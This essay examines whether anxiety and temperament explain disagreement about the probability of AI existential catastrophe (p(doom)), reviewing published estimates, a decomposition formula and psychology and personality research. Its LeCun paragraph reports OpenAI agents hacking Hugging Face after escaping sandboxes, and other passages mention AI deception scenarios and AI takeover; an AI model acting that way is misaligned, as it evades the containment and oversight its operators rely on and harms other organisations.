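# Anxiety, temperament and disagreement about AI risk

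## What it means to say that AI worry comes from anxiety

An existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) would be human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, uses "catastrophic" for harm that reaches about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and "existential" for harm that allows no recovery. Researchers, executives and commentators often give the probability of an existential catastrophe as a single percentage, called p(doom). People who have studied the same arguments give estimates from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

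One common explanation for disagreement about AI risk is temperament. On this account, the concerned, who give high estimates of the risk, are anxious or over-cautious by nature, and the sceptics, who give low estimates, are calm or reckless. This explanation combines several claims about psychology with one about AI, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

### What a p(doom) figure is

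Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now runs the company AMI Labs, gives one of the lowest estimates. In April 2024 he put the risk below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is still not worried "at all" about extinction. At the other end, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said in 2024 that AI was 99.9% likely to eliminate humanity within a century. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his figure as 99.99%. Elon Musk puts the risk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10% to 25%.

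There is no agreed method for producing these numbers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out that history offers no precedent or close analogy from which to calculate one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, contrasts this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. A p(doom) has no such evidence behind it and is a personal judgement based mostly on prior beliefs. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and is far more worried, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported.

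Gold concludes that employees of AI companies should stop publishing these numbers because the public takes them for expert measurements. Gold grants, however, that the numbers can help people compare beliefs, and researchers studying temperament need them only for that purpose.

The estimates still need to be compared with care because they refer to different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems' goals in line with what people intend, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's 25%, from September 2025, was the chance of things going "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in April 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future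 within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart on Simon Fraser University's website, includes a warning against direct comparison for this reason.

Hinton has given two estimates of the existential threat from AI. In 2024 he put it at "more than 50 percent", in a remark collected in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That was his independent impression, and he lowered it to 10–20% to account for the views of people who disagreed with him. Growiec and Prettner list the first estimate, as about 50%, and Axios lists the second, so their lists differ but both are correct.

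Nor is a high figure a sign of fear in itself. Inside an AI laboratory, Axios observed, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear what they would hear if an aircraft maker's head of safety quoted the same odds for a plane. Growiec and Prettner's arithmetic shows how uncertainty alone can produce an alarming number. They divide p(doom) into four probabilities:

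- p₁, that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the period in question;
- p₂, that it then takes over the main decisions;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- p₄, that an AI whose goals start out good proves impossible to correct later.

These combine as follows:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone with no idea about any of the four probabilities might set each at 0.5. The sum is then 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Anxiety plays no part in this calculation, yet the result is close to the 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, gave in July 2023.

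The same formula shows where temperament could enter. The answer is 30% if each probability is 0.6 and 10% if each is 0.4, so a person who leans slightly towards the gloomy answer at every step ends up with three times the estimate of someone who leans slightly the other way. Leanings this small do not produce the most extreme estimates. Growiec and Prettner had to set three of the four probabilities at 0.01 to reproduce LeCun's figure. They made takeover and misalignment certain to reproduce the estimate of over 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations, and they did not come from LeCun or Yudkowsky. Still, either figure seems hard to reach without a different picture of what AI is, and Severin Field's 2025 survey of experts found roughly that kind of divide.

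### Worley's guess

In 2023 Gordon Worley, who had worked on formal theories of AI alignment, suggested the temperament explanation on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been debated. Worley guessed that high concern would be most common among anxious people who distrust strangers and prefer to stay at home. Low concern would be most common among trusting, thrill-seeking people who feel little fear, and people with average personalities would fall in between. If so, some disputes about AI might persist even among people who agree on the evidence, because they weigh risks of every kind differently. Worley named Yudkowsky, Christiano and LeCun as examples of high, middling and low concern, but did not know whether any of them fit the profiles. Worley also asked readers to report their level of concern about AI, their tolerance of risk in everyday life and anything unusual about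 their personality.

The four self-reports in the thread, including Worley's, show no consistent pattern. Worley reported high concern, low risk tolerance and a tendency to anxiety, which fits the guess. A former professional poker player who is comfortable with climbing and scuba diving reported very low neuroticism and being very calm in emergencies, but gave an estimate close to Christiano's, far above what most of the public believes. The founder of a technology company reported medium to high concern, medium risk tolerance and some fairly dangerous hobbies. Someone who trains neural networks reported medium concern and low risk tolerance.

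Four volunteers from one forum are weak evidence, and none had low concern, so half of the guess went untested. The poker player does count against a strong version of the explanation, that only fearful people could reach a high estimate.

LeCun was blunter, telling Forlini that followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major danger, suffer from "paranoia" inside the AI laboratories and make poor decisions because of it. Valentine, another LessWrong writer, traces the worry to trauma. The mathematician Tim Gowers's account of himself doesn't fit these explanations very well, because his unease kept him away from the arguments about AI. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that his "anxiety of choice" was until recently climate change, and that part of him had resisted thinking about AI at all because a high estimate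 of the risk would have brought moral responsibilities he preferred to avoid.

### The psychological terms

The temperament explanation is about trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious in many situations. State anxiety is how anxious a person feels now, and it rises and falls with events. A normally calm person waiting for a biopsy result may have high state anxiety for a week despite low trait anxiety.

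Neuroticism is a tendency toward worry, sadness and other negative feelings, so it is broader than trait anxiety. It is one of the Big Five personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Because many personality studies measure the Big Five, evidence about "anxious people" is often evidence about neuroticism. A person can score fairly high on neuroticism because they are prone to sadness, without worrying much.

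AI anxiety is fear of AI itself, and researchers measure it with questionnaires about AI. A finding that people with high AI anxiety expect more harm from AI is therefore close to circular. It is also almost no evidence about temperament, because someone can be afraid of AI and of little else.

Risk aversion is about choices, while p(doom) is a belief. A risk-averse person will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a danger. If there is a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the expected loss is $100. Someone who pays $150 for insurance is risk-averse, even though they agree with the insurer about the 1%. Growiec and Prettner keep the two apart. They ask how high a p(doom) a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth, and decline to predict p(doom) itself. Worley's template mixed them by using questions about risk tolerance to test a guess that was largely about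 anxiety.

Most of the evidence on temperament consists of correlations. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such tendency. Its square gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common, so a correlation of 0.2 between anxiety and worry about AI means that they share about 4% of their variation. If both scores follow the usual bell curve and two people are picked at random, the more anxious person will also be the more worried about AI about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If everybody had the same level of anxiety, the spread of worry (its standard deviation) would shrink by only about 2%.

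Such a correlation can be real, and a survey of a thousand people will easily detect it, but most of the differences between people have other causes. Shares of this size are not unusual in research on AI worry. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and behaviour, built a statistical model of who worries about AI, using mainly demographic facts, and it accounted for 8% of the variation in concern.

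### Four claims in one

Someone who says that AI worry comes from anxiety may mean any of the following:

1. Anxious people are on average more worried about AI.
2. Anxiety causes the higher estimates.
3. Anxiety explains why informed people disagree.
4. The high estimates are therefore wrong.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, some residents of a town below an old dam might expect the dam to fail.

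If a survey finds that the anxious residents are also the ones who expect a failure, their anxiety may not have caused the expectation. They may have read the inspection report, come to expect a failure, and slept badly ever since, or living right under the wall may have caused both the anxiety and the expectation. Similarly, according to Forlini, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly of distress because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. A questionnaire in those offices might well find anxiety and high risk estimates together because the estimates caused the anxiety. Trait anxiety is less open to this confusion than state anxiety because it is stable over years, but people who fill in a personality questionnaire during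 a bad month may describe how they feel that month rather than how they usually feel.

Now suppose that anxiety does add a few percentage points to a nervous resident's guess. Two engineers have examined the dam, and one puts the chance of failure at 2% and the other at 60%. They may be equally calm, and differ because only one of them trusts the tests of the concrete. Anxiety would then affect opinion in the town without explaining why the engineers disagree.

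The dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander raises the engineers' problem. Pinker, a psychologist, has been a sceptic in print since 2018. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with human extinction as one of its endings. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI extinguishes humanity between one in five and one in three. Both men are already familiar with the arguments. Anyone who wants to explain their disagreement by anxiety has to show that they differ in anxiety and that the difference is large enough to move a person from scepticism to an estimate of one in three. A correlation of 0.2 in a survey of the public would not show either.

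Finally, suppose the engineers differ only in temperament. They have read the same report and accept the same tests, but one is nervous and the other is calm. The dam may still break. If anxiety can make the nervous engineer's estimate of the risk too high, calm can just as well make the other's too low, so someone has to inspect the dam to find out which estimate is closer.

LeCun made both kinds of remark in his interview with Forlini. "Paranoia" describes the people who disagree with him. He also discussed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". That is a claim about AI systems, and if it is right, it is a reason for a lower estimate of the risk, whether the people making it are nervous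 or calm.

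## How anxiety can change a judgement of risk

People who are afraid of flying tend to think flights are more likely to go wrong. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* reports that, among 115 people, anxiety about flying had a correlation of 0.65 with the probability they gave to bad events on a flight. In a randomly chosen pair of such people, the more anxious one will give the higher estimate more than 70% of the time.

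Anxiety and judgements of AI risk may be closely linked because the judgement came first. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,000 people about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated which traits, such as warmth or fairness, each job requires, how far AI could ever have those traits, and how much they would fear AI in the job. Fear was correlated with the mismatch between what the job needs and what people thought AI could offer. This correlation doesn't show which came first, but it fits a person who first decides that a machine would make a bad judge and then dislikes the prospect.

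To show that anxiety raises an estimate of risk, researchers have to change how people feel and see whether their estimates change, or trace the steps by which the feeling affects the estimate. Psychologists have proposed several such mechanisms, some much better supported than others.

### Noticing threats and reading ambiguous facts

Anxiety may affect a person's estimate of risk before they weigh any evidence, by drawing their attention to signs of danger and making them favour the more threatening reading of an ambiguous fact. For example, LeCun saw the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a case of badly designed sandboxes, while someone else might see it as evidence that companies can't control their own agents. A person who takes the more threatening reading of every such story will end up with a high estimate without exaggerating any single fact.

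Anxious young people tend to interpret ambiguous situations more negatively than non-anxious ones. *Is anxiety associated with negative interpretations of ambiguity in children and adolescents*, a meta-analysis of 345 results from 75 studies, found a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70). With a difference of that size, an anxious child picked at random would give a more negative interpretation than a non-anxious one about 67 times in 100. The results varied a great deal between studies.

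Interpreting a situation negatively is different from estimating a probability, though. A negative interpretation may also be right, as when a child correctly thinks that her classmates are laughing at her. And findings about children's social worries may not apply to how adults read news about AI agents.

The idea that bad feelings make people look harder for danger has less support. In the first study in *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain*, researchers showed participants film clips meant to produce positive or negative emotions. The clips changed how people said they felt, but not their judgement of avalanche risk or their attention to danger signs. Because the clips targeted good and bad feelings in general, this result doesn't rule out an effect of anxiety in particular.

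### Vivid scenarios

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. Someone who worries about the same catastrophe every night will find it easy to picture, and may take that ease as a sign that it is likely.

Detailed stories make the problem worse because detail makes a story easier to picture and also less probable. Suppose that a scenario reaches human extinction in five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 33%, and each further step can only lower it. A reader of *AI 2027* who comes away with a clear picture of how extinction might happen has learned that one path is conceivable, and may feel that they have learned more. (The total risk can still be high if there are many other paths.)

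*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study by Efendic in which changing what people recalled affected their risk judgements more than changing their feelings did. That supports the idea that availability influences judged risk, but it doesn't show that anxiety makes examples easier to recall. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people will think of films, forecasts and analogies instead. A calm sceptic may just as readily think of failed predictions of doom and reach a low estimate by the same shortcut.

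### The affect heuristic

People usually judge a technology to be less risky the more useful they think it is. In the world, however, risk and benefit often go together, because people would soon abandon a technology that was both dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, explained that people base both judgements on a general feeling. Someone asked about nuclear power, for example, judges its risks and its benefits by how much they like or dislike it overall. The inverse relationship between the two ratings was stronger when participants had to answer under time pressure, as one would expect if they were relying on a quick impression.

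Finucane and colleagues' second experiment tested the causal claim, and Efendic and colleagues repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a text about each technology that described either its risk or its benefit as high or low, and rated everything again. The important rating is the one that the text did not mention.

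| Text described | Rating the text did not mention | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went the way the theory predicts. The exception is the one most relevant to the idea that anxiety inflates judged risk. Only the last two rows concern judged risk, and of those only the low-benefit text should have raised it. That text convinced people that the benefits were small, but their risk ratings stayed about the same. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such a text may not stir much feeling. The experiment is better evidence that enthusiasm lowers judged risk than that dislike raises it, so it is at least as useful for explaining why some people are sceptical as why others are concerned.

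The experiment also did not test whether a change in feeling connects the two ratings. Some participants may simply have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". It is also unclear whether anxious people rely on the shortcut more than others. The pattern was somewhat stronger in participants who were in a pleasant mood, whereas earlier work had found that a bad mood strengthened it. Few participants felt bad at the time, so the replication provides little evidence about people in a bad mood.

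A survey of AI experts and the German public found the same opposition between risk and benefit. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), a press account, reports that both groups exhibited the affect heuristic and dates the survey to early 2023. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues described the study in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. The study compared 1,100 members of the public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each participant saw 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71 about what AI will do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be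 good or bad overall.

People who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.64 in the public and −0.30 among the experts. The two ratings shared about 41% of their variation in the public and 9% among the experts. If this happened because people judged both risk and benefit by how they felt about AI, the experts did so too, but much less. However, Brauner and colleagues did not measure feelings, and they suggest that people may make the two ratings consistent to avoid an ambivalent verdict. Some of the correlation could also come from the random selection of statements, since people who got grimmer ones would report more risk and less benefit.

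The ratings of likelihood are more relevant to p(doom). Members of the public who saw more risk in AI also rated the listed developments as slightly more likely (a correlation of 0.21). Among the experts, the correlation was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. These results suggest that seeing AI as risky is largely separate from expecting many developments from it. They don't directly test beliefs about catastrophe, because the list mixed welcome developments with terrible ones.

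The risk ratings are a poor measure of the probability of disaster. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the personal risk at 42 for an AI that destroys humanity and at 61 for an AI that "knows everything about me". The experts' ratings were 31 and 74. Presumably people rated the destruction of humanity lower because they thought it less likely, and did not account for how much worse it would be. Any study that asks how "risky" AI is will get an answer that mixes likelihood, harm and perhaps dislike.

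### Fear and anger

Not all negative emotions raise estimates of risk. Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and preferred the safer option, while angry people were optimistic and took more risks, much like happy people. Lerner and Keltner suggest that fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and that people carry this sense over into judgements about other things.

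Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers induced fear or anger in a larger, nationally representative sample of Americans. According to the summary in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, angry participants gave lower probabilities than fearful ones for both terrorism and routine risks. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to AI risk, because the researchers changed the emotion, measured probabilities and asked about a danger to the whole country. But comparing fear with anger can't show whether fear raised the estimates or anger lowered them. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) adds that angry participants also favoured tougher policies than fearful ones did. By analogy, a person who is angry with AI companies might want strict regulation and still give a fairly low p(doom).

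Lerner and Keltner measured emotion as a lasting trait in the first three of their four studies. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated those three with 780 American adults in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. Their measure of trait fear included a standard questionnaire on trait anxiety. Participants rated how likely they were to experience each of 23 events, such as a heart attack, a stolen car or a doubled income, compared with people of the same age and gender.

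The more fearful participants were more pessimistic about their own futures, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism. Fear accounted for about 15% of the variation in optimism, compared with 4% in the earlier example of anxiety and AI worry. Cheerful traits predicted optimism slightly more strongly than fear predicted pessimism, with correlations of 0.46 for happiness and 0.48 for hope.

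The results for anger did not quite match Lerner and Keltner's account. Among people with the same levels of fear and happiness, the angrier ones were more optimistic overall, but only because they expected more good events. They were as pessimistic as fearful people about bad events. This finding is in some tension with the 2001 result, and because an AI catastrophe is a bad event, it gives little reason to expect that angry people will play it down. Fear also had no detectable link with choices between a safe and a risky programme against a pandemic, although the original study had found one. Chambers (2024) titled the editor's decision from the peer review *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

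Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions. Their own results are therefore correlations and can't show that fear caused the pessimism.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people find uncertainty harder to bear than others do. Psychologists call this intolerance of uncertainty and measure it by asking people how well statements about uncertain situations describe them. It is correlated with anxiety but is a separate trait. According to one influential account, anxious people faced with an uncertain threat overestimate both how likely it is and how bad it will be. They then avoid the situation, so they never find out that they were wrong.

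AI should be a strong test of the idea that discomfort with uncertainty can change a judgement of risk, because even Hinton calls the probabilities a wild guess. Someone who can't bear an open question might assume the worst. The same discomfort could also make a person confident that nothing will happen, since either answer ends the uncertainty.

The evidence that anxiety changes judgements of risk is thin. *Affective forecasting during a horror attraction* (FitzGibbon, Morriss and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that used imagined situations. In one, people with high intolerance of uncertainty expected worse outcomes than others did, even in pleasant situations. The other found no connection between the trait and how anxious people expected to feel. Most of this research is also about how people expect to feel, which is different from whether they expect a bad event.

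### When the danger is human extinction

Very little of this evidence concerns a danger to everyone. Most of it concerns dangers to the person making the estimate, such as plane crashes, avalanches, heart attacks and car theft. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare their own chances with those of others like them. A fearful person might rate their chances as poor because they think the world is dangerous, or because they think they are unluckier or less capable than other people. Only the first belief would raise an estimate of human extinction, in which everybody fares the same. The correlation of −0.39 could reflect either belief or both, so we can infer little from its size about how strongly trait anxiety should affect p(doom).

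Extinction from AI is also remote from most people's daily lives, which may weaken the effect of fear. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* reports that psychological distance alters the relationship between fear and risk-taking. The study dealt with choices rather than probabilities, but it is still a reason to doubt that a fear strong enough to keep someone off a plane would have as much effect in an argument about machines that nobody has built yet. The danger may not feel remote, however, to someone who works in an AI laboratory.

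Avoidance could even reverse the expected pattern, because an anxious person who finds the subject unbearable may never read the arguments and so may keep the vague, modest estimate they began with. Gowers's resistance to thinking about AI is one example. If many anxious people do the same, the people who stay to debate AI risk will be calmer than those who left, and a survey of the debaters would understate any effect of anxiety. Avoidance might also keep a frightened person's estimate high, by keeping them away from the sceptics' replies. Neither possibility seems to have been tested in an experiment on AI, and the two would be hard to tell apart in a questionnaire that reached only people willing to answer questions about extinction.

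### Whether anxious people are less accurate

A worried person has not necessarily misjudged a risk. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) noted in *Risk as Feelings* that nearly all theories of risky choice assume people assess how likely and how desirable an outcome is, then combine the two. A person can worry because an outcome seems likely or because it would be bad. A parent who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% and loses sleep over it may have the same estimate as a colleague who isn't worried.

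To find out whether anxious people get probabilities wrong, researchers need to compare their predictions with what happened. FitzGibbon and colleagues did this for predicted feelings, with 1,029 visitors to a haunted house in Denmark, a 50-minute walk through 55 rooms with live actors. Visitors predicted how strongly they would feel various emotions, then reported afterwards how strongly they had felt them. Those with high intolerance of uncertainty expected to be more nervous, scared and afraid than other visitors did, and they were. Their predictions of those emotions were no more biased than anyone else's. They did overestimate how sad, miserable and angry they would be, but few visitors felt these emotions strongly, and the questions about them formed a less reliable scale.

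The less tolerant visitors correctly predicted their fear but overestimated their misery. However, they were predicting their own reactions, and a person may do that well without being able to judge an external danger, such as whether the haunted house's roof is safe.

On a scale from −4 to 4, Lu and colleagues' participants rated themselves on average 1.28 points less likely than their peers to experience bad events, in line with the common tendency to expect better for oneself than for others. More fearful participants tended to be less optimistic about bad events, with a correlation of −0.36. Roughly, someone more fearful than about 84% of participants would still be expected to score 0.86 on the optimistic side, and someone more fearful than about 98% would be expected to score 0.44. If the correct average is zero, the fearful participants were closer to it than the calm ones.

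The right average may not be exactly zero. For some misfortunes, most people are safer than average because a few people at very high risk pull the average up. Some of the fearful participants may also have had worse prospects than their peers and known it. The study didn't follow participants to see whose cars were stolen, so it can't settle who was more accurate. It does show that a more anxious estimate may be more accurate when the usual estimate is too low. People concerned about AI risk and sceptics disagree about whether the usual estimate of that risk is too low.

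## What personality studies find about the public and about specialists

Psychologists have often compared personality scores with views of AI, but very few have asked people how likely a catastrophe is. Most ask whether people like AI, fear it or expect it to do good. The answers are a poor guide to p(doom) because people have many ordinary reasons to dislike AI. When Clearer Thinking asked participants about 16 issues, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried them far more than the rest. Someone with a high score for concern about AI may mainly be worried about scams.

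Personality surveys of specialists cover groups in which concern about AI is common, so they can help show whether those groups are unusually anxious. Another problem with these surveys is that individual members of the groups don't necessarily give high estimates of AI risk.

### Surveys of the public

Neuroticism seems to matter least when the questions are about AI in general. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) expected neurotic people to have more negative attitudes towards AI, partly because neurotic people in an earlier study had found a humanlike robot eerier than other people did. They registered the prediction in advance and tested it on 298 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants rated 44 statements about their own personality, eight of them about neuroticism, and 12 statements about AI.

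Neuroticism had a correlation of −0.07 with favourable attitudes to AI, too close to zero to count as evidence of a link. With a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to +0.04. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* lists the 12 statements used to measure these attitudes, which include "I am afraid of AI" but nothing about catastrophe. Neurotic people are more prone to fear, so the statement about fear should have made a link easier to find.

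Two other traits correlated more strongly with attitudes to AI. Agreeable people had more favourable attitudes (a correlation of 0.22), and people inclined to believe in conspiracies had less favourable ones (−0.22). Stein and colleagues think trust explains both results, because most people can't check what an AI system does and have to decide whether to trust the companies behind it. Worley guessed that people concerned about AI risk are anxious and distrust strangers. These results fit the guess about distrust better than the one about anxiety, though they are about liking AI, not p(doom).

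Worley also expected thrill-seekers to be less concerned. Stein and colleagues similarly predicted that people who scored high on psychopathy, a trait that goes with impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and little anxiety, would like AI more. The correlation was instead negative (−0.12), and it was no longer distinguishable from zero once they took the other traits into account. Their 11 predictors together, including age and gender, accounted for 14% of the variation in attitudes.

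A link with neuroticism does appear when the questions are about worry. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023, some of whom were randomly chosen to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes first. More neurotic and lonelier people tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favourably. Agreeable people, those with better social lives and those more at ease with technology tended to view it more favourably.

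Most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements, such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world" (quoted in Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Guingrich and Graziano call these p(doom) statements, but agreeing with them is different from giving a probability, since people can worry about a takeover they think unlikely.

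The wording of the questions also makes a link between neuroticism and worry about AI likely. Guingrich and Graziano used a ten-item personality test that measures neuroticism by asking people how far they are "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable". A person who worries about most things will probably agree that they are anxious and that they worry about AI, whatever they think AI will do. The results for loneliness and neuroticism may also be partly the same result, because the two correlate at about 0.36.

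In another survey, researchers asked 351 English-speaking adults whether they agreed with three negative statements about AI: that they fear it, that it will destroy humankind and that it will cause job losses. Earlier surveys in Germany and China had found a small link between negative attitudes to AI and neuroticism, but no link with any other Big Five trait. To find out which part of neuroticism is linked to these attitudes, the researchers measured people's tendencies to fear, anger and sadness separately.

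All three tendencies were associated with negative attitudes, but sadness was the best predictor, accounting for 3.7% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.19). Fear and anger added nothing useful once the researchers had taken sadness into account. Of the three statements, the one about AI destroying humankind had the strongest link with sadness. This is some of the best evidence that temperament is related to belief in a catastrophe, but the link is with sadness more than anxiety. Someone who is often sad may find any bleak prediction easier to believe. The survey measured agreement on a five-point scale, so it can't show whether sad people would put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

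Wissing and Reinhard measured something closer to p(doom) in a 2018 study of 325 people. They described scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work in which an AI deceives people and the deception depends on how intelligent the AI is. Participants rated the scenarios' plausibility and estimated their probability. They also rated the risks of narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks.

Wissing and Reinhard were mainly interested in the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy and narcissism. Machiavellianism and psychopathy helped predict how people saw the risks of narrow AI, even after the researchers accounted for the Big Five, which include neuroticism. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the Dark Triad traits were related to answers about the deception scenarios.

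Wissing and Reinhard's is the only one of these four studies in which people gave probabilities, and those were for deception. A person could think it very likely that an advanced AI would deceive its makers and still expect the makers to notice in time. In terms of Growiec and Prettner's formula, deception is relevant to whether an AI's goals conflict with ours and whether anyone can correct them, but p(doom) also depends on whether such an AI is built and takes over the main decisions.

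### Effective altruists and alignment researchers

LeCun aimed his remark about "paranoia" at effective altruists. The 2018 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in the movement, had an optional section with the same ten-item personality test that Guingrich and Graziano used. About 1,500 people answered the questions on neuroticism, and their average was 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint.

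Age and gender affect personality scores, and effective altruists are younger and more often male than the general population, so the analysts compared them with people of the same age group and gender. Male effective altruists scored lower on neuroticism than other men, though many people had predicted they would score higher. The difference was about 0.39 standard deviations at ages 21 to 30 and 0.37 at ages 31 to 40. If we picked one of these effective altruists and another man of his age at random, the effective altruist would be less neurotic about 60 times in 100.

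The EA Survey also provides a rough test of temperament within the movement. Respondents rated how much priority effective altruists should give to various problems. For each person, the analysts subtracted the average rating for global poverty and mental health from the average for long-term dangers (AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks). People who gave relatively more priority to the long-term dangers scored slightly lower on seeing things from other people's points of view. Neuroticism had no clear link with these priorities after the analysts controlled for age and sex. This is weak evidence against the idea that anxious effective altruists are the ones who turn to AI risk, because AI was one of four dangers in the average and respondents rated the priority of each problem rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

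AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI alignment, got the opposite result. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes its survey of about 125 alignment researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and the difference was largest for neuroticism. A companion survey of about 250 effective altruists also found higher neuroticism than in the general population.

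Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. But they describe the alignment researchers as only "moderately neurotic", and they found that leaders of alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament. The optimism questions were about life in general, so these leaders see themselves as people who expect things to go well, yet they work full-time on preventing a disaster.

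Several differences between the surveys could explain why they disagree about neuroticism.

- **The comparison group.** AE Studio took its figures for the general population from the paper that had validated its personality questionnaire. That sample seems to have consisted entirely of people in Brazil. Some of the apparent difference between alignment researchers and the general population may therefore be a difference between countries.
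- **Age and gender.** Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Young people tend to score a little higher on neuroticism (its correlation with age was −0.13 in Stein and colleagues' sample), and men tend to score lower than women. A comparison group with a different mix could therefore make the researchers look either more or less neurotic than they are.
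- **The questionnaire.** The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey also scored higher than those in the EA Survey, so the comparison group can't be the whole explanation. But the two surveys used different questions, and two items about being anxious or calm may not give the same result as a longer scale.
- **The date.** Six years passed between the surveys, and ChatGPT came out in that time. The movement's mix of ages and genders barely changed, but its members may have become more anxious.

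Greater involvement in the movement is a less likely explanation. AE Studio accepted only effective altruists who spent at least five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. In the EA Survey, people who volunteered for more than five hours a week scored lower on neuroticism than other respondents, so a sample of the most involved members should have scored lower as well.

The EA Survey is better evidence about whether effective altruists are unusually anxious, because it was about six times as large as AE Studio's and compared people of the same age and gender. AE Studio's survey covers people who are more relevant to the dispute about AI, but its result for neuroticism depends on a doubtful comparison. Neither survey shows whether people who work on AI risk are more anxious than their peers in other technical jobs, because neither included such peers.

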